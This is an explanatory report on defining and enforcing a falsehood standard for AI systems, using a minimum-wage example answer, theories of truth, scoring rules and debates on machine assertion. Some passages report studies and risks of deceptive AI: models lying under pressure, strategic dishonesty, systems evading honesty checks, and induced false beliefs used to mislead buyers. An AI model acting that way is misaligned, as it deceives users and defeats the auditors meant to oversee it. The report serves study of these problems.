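# Falsehood as a standard for AI systems: how it can be defined, judged and monitored

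## What would a rule against false AI statements have to specify?

A falsehood standard for AI is a rule that sets how far, and under what conditions, an AI system may state things that are false. The systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Researchers have proposed rules of this kind since at least 2021, with automated filters, auditors or courts to enforce them. Any such rule would have to cope with quite ordinary answers. Here is an invented one, in reply to a user who asks about the minimum wage in the United States:

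> Congress created the federal minimum wage with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1936. The minimum wage is lower today than it was in 1968. Congress will raise it before 2030. Raising it puts teenagers out of work. Even so, a country as rich as the United States ought to pay its lowest earners more.

The date is wrong, which is easy to check, because Congress passed the act in 1938. The comparison with 1968 is ambiguous. It is false in unadjusted dollars, because the hourly rate rose from $1.60 in 1968 to $7.25 in 2009, but true after adjusting for inflation. Nobody yet knows what Congress will do before 2030. Economists have long disagreed about whether minimum wages cost teenagers their jobs. The last sentence is an opinion about what a country owes its workers, which many people would not call true or false.

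### How the question arose

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out the proposal in detail in *Truthful AI* (2021), when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. They worried more about its successors than about GPT-3 itself, which was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. A system that sells things, for example, will produce the statements most likely to lead to a sale, and if nobody rewards truth as well, some of those statements will be falsehoods tailored to each of millions of listeners. The rules that restrain human liars often depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what would count as an intention in a program. Evans and colleagues also thought that a strict rule would have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people, since auditors can watch machines more closely and few would defend a machine's right to lie. They proposed a rule against "negligent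 falsehoods", roughly statements that AI systems of the day could have recognised as too likely to be false.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) warned about "careless speech", meaning small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and one-sided answers, delivered in a confident tone, that do little damage individually but may do a great deal together. They found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth in European Union law, and proposed a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. Evans and colleagues wanted standards to target severe falsehoods first, the kind any well-informed person would call far from the truth. Wachter and colleagues consider subtle errors more dangerous, precisely because experts miss them too. A rule designed to catch severe falsehoods could miss most of these subtle errors.

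Lawmakers have begun trying to regulate chatbots without defining falsehood. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would treat chatbots as consumer products. It would make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Neither house had passed the bill when National Law Review published *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Because liability depends on injury, the liability clause could cover an accurate answer that led to an injury but would not cover a wrong date that hurt nobody.

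### Four things to fix before anyone builds a filter

A rule would have to specify the unit of judgement. The sample answer makes five claims in 55 words. If we count only the date as false for now, the rate is one falsehood per 55 words, per five claims, or per answer. By the last measure, every answer so far contains a falsehood. Evans and colleagues list all of these as possible measures, along with falsehoods per conversation, and point out that the choice creates incentives. If the score is falsehoods divided by claims, a developer can improve it by padding answers with true claims. Adding ten obvious truths to the sample would lower its rate from one in five to one in fifteen without correcting the date.

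They suggest splitting a long statement into claims and judging each one separately, in the context of what came before. Without that context, the sample's "Congress will raise it before 2030" can't be judged, because the reader doesn't know what "it" is. A whole system can also be judged, as well as a single answer. A user who relied on the date cares about that one answer, while a body that certifies chatbots before release needs to know how a system performs across thousands of answers and how bad its worst ones are.

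The rule must also specify what makes a claim false. Evans and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This is hard to dispute, but to apply it a checker has to choose a source to compare the claim with, and that choice can reverse the result. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a user who gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is wrong according to the passage but right about the real world. Wachter and colleagues argue that developers have mostly avoided this choice by equating truth with accuracy against a model's training data, so that whatever the internet repeats most often counts as true.

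Since nobody knows every truth, the rule also has to set a threshold for the probability of falsehood above which a statement breaks it. Evans and colleagues would let this threshold vary with the subject and with how much confidence the system expressed.

The rule would have to specify whether a false statement breaks it even when no one is at fault. Suppose the chatbot took the date from a reputable encyclopedia with a misprint. Evans and colleagues think it would be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the available information supported. A legislature could disagree and impose liability without fault, as the New Jersey bill would for injuries. The rule could instead require reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case of 2024, a customer relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and the airline argued in effect that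 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), the tribunal rejected this argument and considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the information accurate. A rule could also punish only statements that the system making them believes to be false, but enforcing it would require some way of finding out what a system believes.

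Finally, the rule has to specify a ground-truth process, the procedure whose verdict on a claim counts as correct for the purposes of the standard. Evans and colleagues consider small panels of experts, large dispersed groups on the model of Wikipedia, prediction markets (where people bet on answers), and AI systems with or without human partners, and concede that all of these would make errors. A falsehood filter is software that checks a system's claims and flags, corrects or blocks those it judges false. It is best thought of as a way to predict the full process's verdict with fewer resources. Its designers cannot measure how accurate those predictions are until someone has specified the process.

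### Truthful, honest, undeluded

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating truth-telling as one property. Evans and colleagues separate three, and give each a one-line formula. The sign ∀S means "for every statement S", and the arrow means "if the first, then the second":

- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S))
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

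A truthful system states only what is true, an undeluded one believes only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest, because it could state truths that it does not believe. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements meets all three definitions, so meeting them does not make a system useful. The definitions also describe perfection. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, whereas they think complete honesty may be achievable.

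Take the claim about the date again. Truth and belief can combine in four ways:

| | The system believes what it states | The system disbelieves what it states |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | It states 1938 and believes 1938: truthful and honest | It states 1938 and believes 1936: truthful but dishonest |
| **The statement is false** | It states 1936 and believes 1936: honest but not truthful | It states 1936 and believes 1938: neither, and a knowing falsehood |

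The odd-looking combination in the top right-hand cell is a failed deception. The system tries to mislead, but it is mistaken about the year and so gives the right one.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an answer is truthful depends only on the world, while whether it is honest also depends on the system's own picture of the world. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system rates most probable. A weather system with readings for temperature, rain and wind, but none for sunshine, can therefore be wrong about the sun and still be honest if it gives its best guess. They prove that if a system is capable enough and well enough placed to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the system and its developers divide the world into the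 same variables.

There is some evidence that AI systems with more accurate beliefs are not always more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally, to find out what they believed, and then asked about the same facts in situations that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. It counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the neutral one. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87), which makes them less deluded in the vocabulary above, but they also tended to be somewhat less honest (a correlation of −0.60). A test of knowledge would therefore have wrongly ranked the larger models as more trustworthy, judged by this measure of honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, and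 the pattern may not hold for today's.

Sources also differ in how they use "truthful" and "honest". *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which "truthful" means sincerely asserting only what one believes to be true. Evans and colleagues call that "honest", and the rest of this report follows their usage.

A falsehood is a false statement, whatever produced it and whatever its speaker believed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining a hallucination as an incorrect answer that carries no expression of uncertainty. Ren and colleagues use "lie" in its ordinary sense, to mean a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept. A misleading truth is a true statement that leaves the listener with a false belief, as when a chatbot accurately reports every study that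 found job losses from a minimum wage and leaves out the other studies.

"Hallucination", "lie" and "dishonesty" are less clear-cut than they look. When Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so a published hallucination rate may measure something else. Evans and colleagues use "lie" for any false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, whatever the speaker believes. Tests for dishonesty can also miss misleading truths. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own inner judgement, which excludes implied claims and omissions.

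### Three senses of "objective"

People may mean different things when they ask whether a falsehood standard could be objective. Some mean factual objectivity, where whether a claim is false does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. The Fair Labor Standards Act would still date from 1938 if every textbook said otherwise. Others mean that verdicts are reproducible, so that independent judges who apply the same procedure to the same claim reach the same result. Lawyers tend to call fault objective when it depends on what a competent speaker should have known, and subjective when it depends on what the actual speaker believed.

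A standard can have one of these and lack another. The sentence about teenagers could be made precise by specifying a particular minimum wage rise in a particular state and the number of people under twenty in work a year later. Whether the rise reduced employment among them would then plausibly be a matter of fact, but two competent economists with the same studies could still reach opposite verdicts. Evans and colleagues cite the effect of minimum wages on unemployment as a question on which people confidently contradict each other without anyone having made an obvious error.

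A rule can produce consistent verdicts that don't depend on whether a statement is true. If a rule counted an opinion as false whenever a majority in a named poll disagreed with it, every judge who looked up the poll would give the same verdict on whether a rich country ought to pay its lowest earners more. That verdict would depend only on what people think. A rule that took one encyclopedia as final would be just as reproducible, but if the encyclopedia misprinted a year, every judge would mark the correct year as false.

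Judges can also disagree about whether a model lied when the facts are not in dispute. Ren and colleagues kept to verifiable matters and left out anything subjective or widely debated. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated verdicts on lying 86.4% of the time. Those verdicts compare what a model stated with what it believed and do not use the true answer, so the disagreements were about what the model had stated or believed.

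A test of fault can also be objective and still leave room for disagreement. Reasonable care, the test in the Air Canada case, is objective because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot or anyone at the airline believed about bereavement fares. But Legal 500 lists as unsettled how much oversight of a chatbot is reasonable and how often a business should test its outputs. Until courts settle such questions, two tribunals could apply the same test to the same false statement about a fare and disagree. A rule against knowing falsehoods, by contrast, makes fault subjective even when the facts are objective. The act dates from 1938, but whether the chatbot broke the rule by saying 1936 would depend on what it believed.

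## When is a statement false, and when is it neither true nor false?

Evans and colleagues think that their minimal definition of truth ("snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white) is enough for a standard. It is compatible with a range of philosophical theories of truth, so nobody has to choose between them first. For example, a checker can find out whether Congress created the minimum wage with an act of 1936 by looking up when Congress passed the act, without investigating the nature of truth.

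That is convincing for dates, but it may not be enough for the other sentences in the sample answer about the minimum wage, which concern an ambiguous comparison, a future vote, a disputed effect and what a rich country ought to do.

### Does the choice of theory change any verdicts?

On a correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches the facts, which don't depend on what anyone believes. On a coherence theory, it is true if it fits into the most coherent overall body of beliefs. Consensus theorists hold that a claim is true if competent inquirers agree on it, either now or, in the version associated with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, at the end of a long enough inquiry. Deflationists think truth needs no explanation of this kind. They hold that to call a claim true is just to make the claim, and that the sentence about snow covers nearly everything there is to say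 about truth.

The statement that Congress passed the act in 1936 is false whichever theory of truth we choose. Congress did not pass it that year, the date conflicts with everything else in the records, and historians agree on 1938. A deflationist needs only the first of these points.

A scientific claim that experts once rejected is a harder test. In 1930 most geologists did not believe that continents move. If truth is whatever experts currently agree on, "continents move" was false in 1930 and true by 1970, although the continents had been moving throughout. A filter running in 1930 would probably have flagged the claim whichever theory of truth its designers favoured, because they had only the evidence and opinions of their day. The choice of theory matters when someone appeals against the old verdict in 1970. A correspondence theorist would call the verdict a mistake, while someone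 who equates truth with current consensus would call it correct when made. Evans and colleagues want many verdicts to be provisional, with penalties reversed where possible if the claim later turns out to be true. This makes little sense unless a verdict can be wrong even when all the experts agree with it, so their proposal excludes the crudest consensus theory.

The theories also disagree about whether a claim such as "a rich country ought to pay its lowest earners more" can be true or false. On a consensus or coherence theory, it could be true in the same way as a claim about a date. Correspondence theorists disagree among themselves about whether there are any facts about what countries owe their workers. A rule against false statements can exempt such claims, and then people can apply it without settling the question.

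The greater practical danger is that a checker adopts a bad theory of truth without noticing. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that "accuracy" often means consistency with a reference dataset fixed in advance, and argue that truth is a broader notion. The designers of a filter that only compares claims with a dataset have in effect adopted a coherence theory, with that dataset as the entire body of beliefs. The minimal definition doesn't support this, because it makes "snow is white" true if snow is white, even when the dataset contradicts it.

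The definition has a problem with claims that are neither true nor false, which philosophers call truth-value gaps. Suppose "it is around 2pm" has no truth value at twenty past two. Then it is false to call the sentence true, but the sentence itself isn't false, so the two halves of the definition no longer match. Sentences that call themselves false cause a worse problem, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed. A rule-maker can keep the definition for claims with a definite meaning and decide separately what to do with the rest.

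### Ambiguous and vague claims

Evans and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. They suggest giving each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and weighting it by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. One could estimate the weights by asking listeners how likely the AI system would be to say it had meant each reading if asked to clarify.

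Here is the calculation with invented numbers. If 80% of listeners hear "tallest", which has an accuracy of 1, and 20% hear "largest by volume", which has an accuracy of 0, the weighted score is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

With a pass mark of 0.7 the statement is acceptable, and with a pass mark of 0.9 it isn't.

Averaging obscures the difference between faults, because different faults can produce the same score. A perfectly clear claim with an 80% chance of being true would also score 0.8. In the Everest case, there is no uncertainty about the mountain, but one listener in five forms a false belief, which the system could have prevented by writing "tallest". The weights also depend on the audience. Economists habitually adjust for inflation, so the sample's claim that the minimum wage is lower today than in 1968 might score 0.9 with them and 0.4 with other readers (these figures are also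 invented).

A rule could instead judge the statement by its most common reading, which gives a definite verdict but doesn't protect the minority who understood something else. Or it could require the system to specify a reading wherever the plausible readings differ in truth value. The sample would then have to read "lower after adjusting for inflation". This looks like the best of the three for an AI system, which can easily add a few words, though a filter would first have to detect the ambiguity.

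Whether a statement is false can also depend on time and place, but this problem is easier to solve. "The minimum wage is lower today than in 1968" could become false after a large enough rise, but an answer given before the rise would not have been false. "The minimum wage is $7.25" is right about the federal rate but wrong about what an employer must pay in California, where state law sets a higher rate. A rule should therefore require each claim to be judged as of the date and place it refers to, which requires a record of when the system made the claim and what information it had about the user's location. If it had none, it could have named the jurisdiction.

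A vague claim stays vague even after someone picks a reading. Suppose a chatbot says that a train will arrive "around 2pm". The claim is true if the train comes at 2.04 and false if it comes at 4pm, but there seems to be no particular minute at which it stops being true. Some philosophers think that the claim is neither true nor false in borderline cases, and others think that truth comes in degrees. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that there is an exact minute but that nobody can know which.

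Evans and colleagues propose a graded score for vague statements, which they describe as a fuzzier notion of accuracy than a probability. On a scale invented for illustration, the claim about the train scores 1 if the train is up to 5 minutes late and loses a sixtieth of a point for each further minute, reaching 0 at 65 minutes. If the train were 20 minutes late, the claim would score 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.5, the claim would pass if the train were 34 minutes late and fail at 36. That cut-off is arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but two judges who applied the scale would reach the same verdict. They would need a different scale if "around 2pm" described a solar eclipse.

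A drawback of averaging graded scores over a whole system is that many half-truths can outweigh one flat falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest counting each claim's fault as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a gives more weight to severe errors. When a = 1, four claims with an accuracy of 0.75 count as much as one with an accuracy of 0, but when a = 2, it takes sixteen.

### Predictions

When the chatbot wrote "Congress will raise it before 2030", no one knew whether the claim was true. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether such claims are already true or false, or become so only when the event happens or fails to happen. A rule can avoid the question by relying on how probable the event was, given the evidence available at the time. For a claim about the weather on a day next year, Evans and colleagues would have evaluators make their own estimate from the area's usual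 weather and compare the claim with it.

Evaluators can estimate the chance that Congress will raise the minimum wage, but less reliably than the chance of rain, and they should expect to disagree about it more. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that past data can yield real predictions about things governed by physical laws, such as the weather, but that social data can do so only if the future resembles the past. He cites software that predicted where crimes would occur and was in some cases accurate less than 1% of the time.

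Once outcomes are known, a scoring rule can grade the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system puts the chance of a rise before 2030 at 30%. The table shows its expected score if it states that figure or a different one.

| Stated probability of a rise | Score if Congress raises the wage | Score if it does not | Expected score, if the chance is 30% |
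|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The scoring rule is "proper" because the system does best by stating the probability it actually assigns. If the system assigns probability q and states probability p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

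Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If evaluators used the plain difference instead of the squared one, the system's expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating 0%. It would do better by declaring a rise impossible, which it doesn't believe.

The sample answer gives no probability, so a rule-maker would have to decide how confident "Congress will raise it" sounds. If listeners take it to mean 95%, the expected score is about 0.63, three times as bad as the candid forecast. A rule could instead require a probability or a caveat for any prediction that informed people are unsure about.

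No single outcome can show that a forecast of 30% was false. Evaluators can check calibration over many forecasts, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But calibration isn't enough. If it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. A calibrated system that was better at telling rainy days from dry ones would have a lower Brier score.

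Evans and colleagues suggest comparing individual forecasts with both the ground-truth process and a benchmark group of AI systems. If the chance is 20% under the ground-truth process and the benchmark systems forecast 40%, a system that forecasts 30% has done better than the benchmark, and Evans and colleagues would not count the error against it.

### Opinions, disputed causes and stories

Whether liquorice tastes good, or whether a country ought to pay its lowest earners more, may not be a question with a true answer. Some philosophers think that such sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Others think that they are true relative to a person's tastes or values, and moral realists think that at least the moral ones are true or false in the ordinary way. An exemption spares the evaluators from taking sides. (Courts have their own tests for telling opinion from fact.)

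The exemption should cover only the opinion. "A country as rich as the United States ought to pay its lowest earners more" presupposes that the United States is rich, which anyone can check, and "most Americans think it ought to" is a claim about survey results. The standard also has to close a loophole, since a system could begin every sentence with "I think" and so turn claims about the world into claims about itself, which are much harder to check. Evans and colleagues discuss the sentence "I think the sun is bright today" and suggest that evaluators could treat it as a direct claim about the sun unless the system has clearly disavowed that reading. By the same reasoning, "I think Congress passed the act in 1936" gives a false date.

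The claim that raising the minimum wage puts teenagers out of work poses a different problem, because competent economists would disagree about even a precise version of it. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators leave the dispute open and judge how confident the statement is instead. "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would count as negligent, but a version that mentioned the disagreement and invited the reader to look further would be acceptable. A statement that gives a precise probability can still be very confident, as when someone claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist.

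The rule can then prohibit true statements. If minimum wages do not in fact reduce employment, a flat statement that they don't is true, but it still breaks the rule because nobody could justify that much confidence. That seems defensible, but people should not describe the violation as a finding that the system said something false.

Evans and colleagues would let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees, because they want AI systems to be able to challenge a consensus that might be mistaken. They also see a risk that every answer will come with caveats that nobody reads, like an app's terms of service. They hope that irritated users will prefer systems with fewer caveats, and that developers will respond by building systems that need fewer. They concede that a skilled deceiver could mislead some users even with unconfident statements,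 so a rule might have to require a system that departs from the consensus to report what the consensus is. That report would also need checking. Li and colleagues list "consensus illusion" as a type of hallucination, in which an answer reflects a narrow range of views but gives the impression of broad agreement.

Fiction needs a different kind of exemption. If a user asks for a short story in which Congress passes the act in 1936, the date misleads nobody. The same is true of what a chatbot says when a user asks it to play a senator from an imaginary country. These statements are exempt because the user knows about the pretence, so the exemption shouldn't extend to a company that gives its chatbot the persona of a qualified doctor without telling anyone. It also shouldn't cover answers to factual questions asked during a game. A user who interrupts a role-play about a shipwreck to ask whether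 seawater is safe to drink wants a true answer, and a filter that exempted the whole conversation would miss a false one.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

If fiction is exempt because nobody asserts it, the exemption may cover everything a chatbot says, since some philosophers think that chatbots never assert anything. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how asserting something differs from merely uttering words. It would be absurd for someone to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. It would not be absurd for a pupil to read "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then add "but I don't believe that it is", because the pupil is not vouching for the worksheet's sentence, as someone asserting it would be.

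Whether a program can vouch for anything depends partly on what assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of theory, which define assertions by the norms that govern them, by their effects, by their causes, or by the commitments that go with them. Chatbots are least likely to count as asserting anything under the theories about causes, because those causes are usually beliefs and intentions.

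Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take this line of thought furthest in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence about 1936 isn't literally false, because it has no literal meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that it takes little for language to be meaningful. They argue that the existing theory of human language applies to chatbots unchanged, without any assumption about mental states, and that even people's words can depart from what they have in mind. This dispute matters less for a standard of falsehood than it might seem, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge,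 from these outputs, and it is hard to see why people could not acquire false beliefs too.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, grant that ChatGPT's text looks like the sort of thing that can be true or false, but argue that the program is indifferent to which it is. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to the passage quoted in a Language Log post about their article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt held that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. "Soft" bullshit is speech produced without concern for its truth, and "hard" bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about that lack of concern. Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and think it may be hard bullshit if the program has intentions,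 for example because of how its makers designed it.

Even if chatbots produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, a rule against falsehood would still distinguish a correct date from a wrong one. A rule against bullshit would not, because bullshit need not be false. A chatbot that gives the correct date, 1938, with no concern for the truth is bullshitting just as much as one that says 1936. The argument that chatbots bullshit is a stronger objection to a rule against knowing falsehoods, which would prohibit nothing if no system had beliefs to contradict.

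Indifference also probably does not describe every current system. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) distinguish models trained only to predict text from models that developers have further trained for correctness. The second kind may have what they call a descriptive function, which roughly means that their outputs are supposed to be true or informative. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that even these models assert anything. They argue that assertion is a social practice governed by norms, and that only something others can sanction for breaking those norms can take part.

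Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions in this argument. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and training on human feedback may be enough for some of them to meet the second. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third, because there is little reason to believe that they are conscious or care about anything. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaints button but can't be punished.

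Almotahari (2025) reaches the same conclusion through a moral argument in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. In the ideal case, a speaker who tells someone something takes the listener's aims into account and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and thinks we owe respect in return to anyone who shows it. He argues that we owe language models no such respect, so they cannot be showing it, and that without it they cannot assert. He allows that we might still learn from them as we learn from a reliable clock.

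On the other side, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They recommend starting from what the systems observably do, such as answering questions, instead of from the low-level details of how they work. Williams and Bayne find a more cautious case for assertion in how chatbots behave. Chatbots are arguably meant to be informative. They also seem to ask, warn and pretend, and they defend, explain and retract their claims much as people do. Williams and Bayne compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partially. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and think that chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of abilities.

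Two compromises would keep the rule's vocabulary without attributing minds to chatbots. One is that a chatbot speaks for someone else, like a child whose father sends her to the shop for flour. This suits an airline's chatbot, and it fits Rehak's view that complaints about false outputs belong with the companies that deploy the systems, since only they have interests and perhaps knowledge of the truth. It suits a general-purpose chatbot less well because, as Williams and Bayne object, there is usually no identifiable person whose claim the chatbot is passing on. The other compromise is that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports a version of this view by the philosopher Quentin Ruyant, who accepts that the text becomes news or scientific prose once people use it as such. This concession matters here because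 a reader who finds the wrong date in a news article isn't playing make-believe.

A rule based on how listeners take the words doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Almotahari reports that defenders of machine assertion have pointed out that an airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether a person or a computer makes it. He rejects their conclusion about assertion, but the rule doesn't need it. We call a clock wrong without supposing that it asserted the time, and inspectors test shop scales against a legal standard of accuracy without attributing beliefs to the scales. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that philosophical debates should not delay responses to falsehoods whose effects are easy to observe. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who base beliefs and decisions on a system's outputs have already given those outputs some standing as evidence,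 so they cannot consistently exempt the outputs from challenge and correction whenever it is convenient.

Some people believe horoscopes and parodies, so a rule that counted every listener's misunderstanding as a falsehood would penalise a chatbot for writing either. The test would have to be how a reasonable listener would understand the words in their setting, and a filter would have to recognise that setting. Some evidence suggests that language models can do this. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether a speaker made sense when she said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". When she was reading the first half from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with their reasoning mode on, and by 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, the rises were only 6 and 15 points. But the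 models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about a famous philosophical paradox, so they may do worse with a parody or a half-serious role-play that no textbook discusses.

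## Should the rule judge the statement, the system's belief or the care taken?

Even when a chatbot's statement is undisputed and false, the rule still has to settle whether anyone did wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light. The hats block only UVB, a small part of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. A rule could depend on whether the system believed the claim, whether the claim was false, or whether the system should have known better. These tests can give different results. If the manufacturer's data sheet contained a convincing error, the system may have believed a false claim that it had no reason to doubt.

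### Judging the belief

A rule against knowingly stating falsehoods requires only that a system not contradict its own beliefs. Any system that has beliefs could in principle do this, even though no system can know everything.

Such a rule also targets the falsehoods that worry people most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now hallucinate less, but that researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty, in which a system gives false information to further a broader goal. If accidental errors keep falling, dishonest statements could make up more of the falsehoods that remain. The tests by Ren and colleagues suggested that greater knowledge alone doesn't prevent them.

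At least one developer, Anthropic, already asks for something close to this rule. Its guidance for Claude, as *Constitutional adapters* reproduces it, sets a standard of honesty well above what many accounts of human ethics require. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute constraint but wants it to work much like one, partly because Claude's influence on society differs from any individual's.

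An auditor might be able to check honesty without finding out what is true. *Position* (2026) defines honesty as not producing outputs that the system's own probabilities indicate are false or misleading. The auditor could ask the same question in several adversarial wordings and compare the system's expressed confidence with its internal probabilities. If the hat seller sounded more certain when a customer seemed keen to buy, while its internal probability stayed at 30%, that would be evidence of dishonesty.

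This works only if the internal probabilities amount to beliefs. A language model assigns probabilities to words, which depend on phrasing as well as on what is likely to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition, accepts that researchers can sometimes tell what a model assesses as true, but calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they can't. Rehak thinks current systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. Evans and colleagues are more open to machine beliefs, and expect a good method of ascribing them to predict what a system does when it acts competently and to correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. Researchers would have to study models' internal activity to find out whether they have such a method.

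Evans and colleagues see three problems with enforcing honesty alone, even if a method of checking it worked on some systems. One is that the method would also have to work on systems whose developers don't want it to. A developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Training might also produce such a system by accident, if escaping the honesty checks earned more reward. A certifier could approve only designs whose beliefs it knew how to identify, but this would restrict developers and cost them money, and the rule would cover few systems if few developers took part.

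Another problem is that a large system may have no single believer. Evans and colleagues compare it to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. We might say that the company lied, though she didn't. Suppose the hat shop uses one model to read laboratory reports, a second to write sales points and a third to talk to customers. The first model has the correct result, but the third was given only the words "blocks ultraviolet light". *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* proposes using the judgement of the model responsible for the claim at the time it made its final claim. This is precise enough to build a test on, but it would not hold the hat shop responsible, because the third model believed what it told the customer. A rule about truth could hold the shop responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

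Finally, a system can satisfy an honesty rule by changing its beliefs. If training rewards sales and punishes dishonesty, the system can do well on both by coming to believe that the hats block everything. A developer could also induce the false belief on purpose, perhaps only while the system talks to a customer, so that it misled buyers without impairing its other work. Evans and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something anyone had observed. It seems to me the hardest of the three problems to answer, because even a perfect lie detector would not catch a system that believes what it says.

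Evans and colleagues would therefore keep honesty as an extra test when certifying a system. If a system is usually right and its outputs always match its beliefs, its rare errors probably weren't selected to do harm. Outputs that contradict the system's beliefs give evaluators reason to worry, even when each one would pass a test of truth.

### Judging the statement alone

A strict rule of truthfulness avoids these difficulties. Evaluators would test the hats and compare the result with the claim. A deluded system would break the rule just as a lying one would, and nobody would have to decide which component believed what.

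The drawback is that the rule punishes errors nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that a bridge is open, two minutes after a lorry has hit it and before anyone has reported the accident. The statement is false, but no amount of care would have prevented it. A penalty could only make the system say less or add a warning to every statement about a bridge.

Evans and colleagues consider such penalties unfair, but the unfairness may not trouble everyone, since it falls on software. A strict rule also makes the company that profits from the chatbot pay for its mistakes, and it saves the expense of arguing about what information the chatbot could have had. But these are better reasons for compensating the driver than for certifying one system as less truthful than another. If two equally careful systems answered the same question, one just before the accident and one just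 after, a strict rule would mark down only the second.

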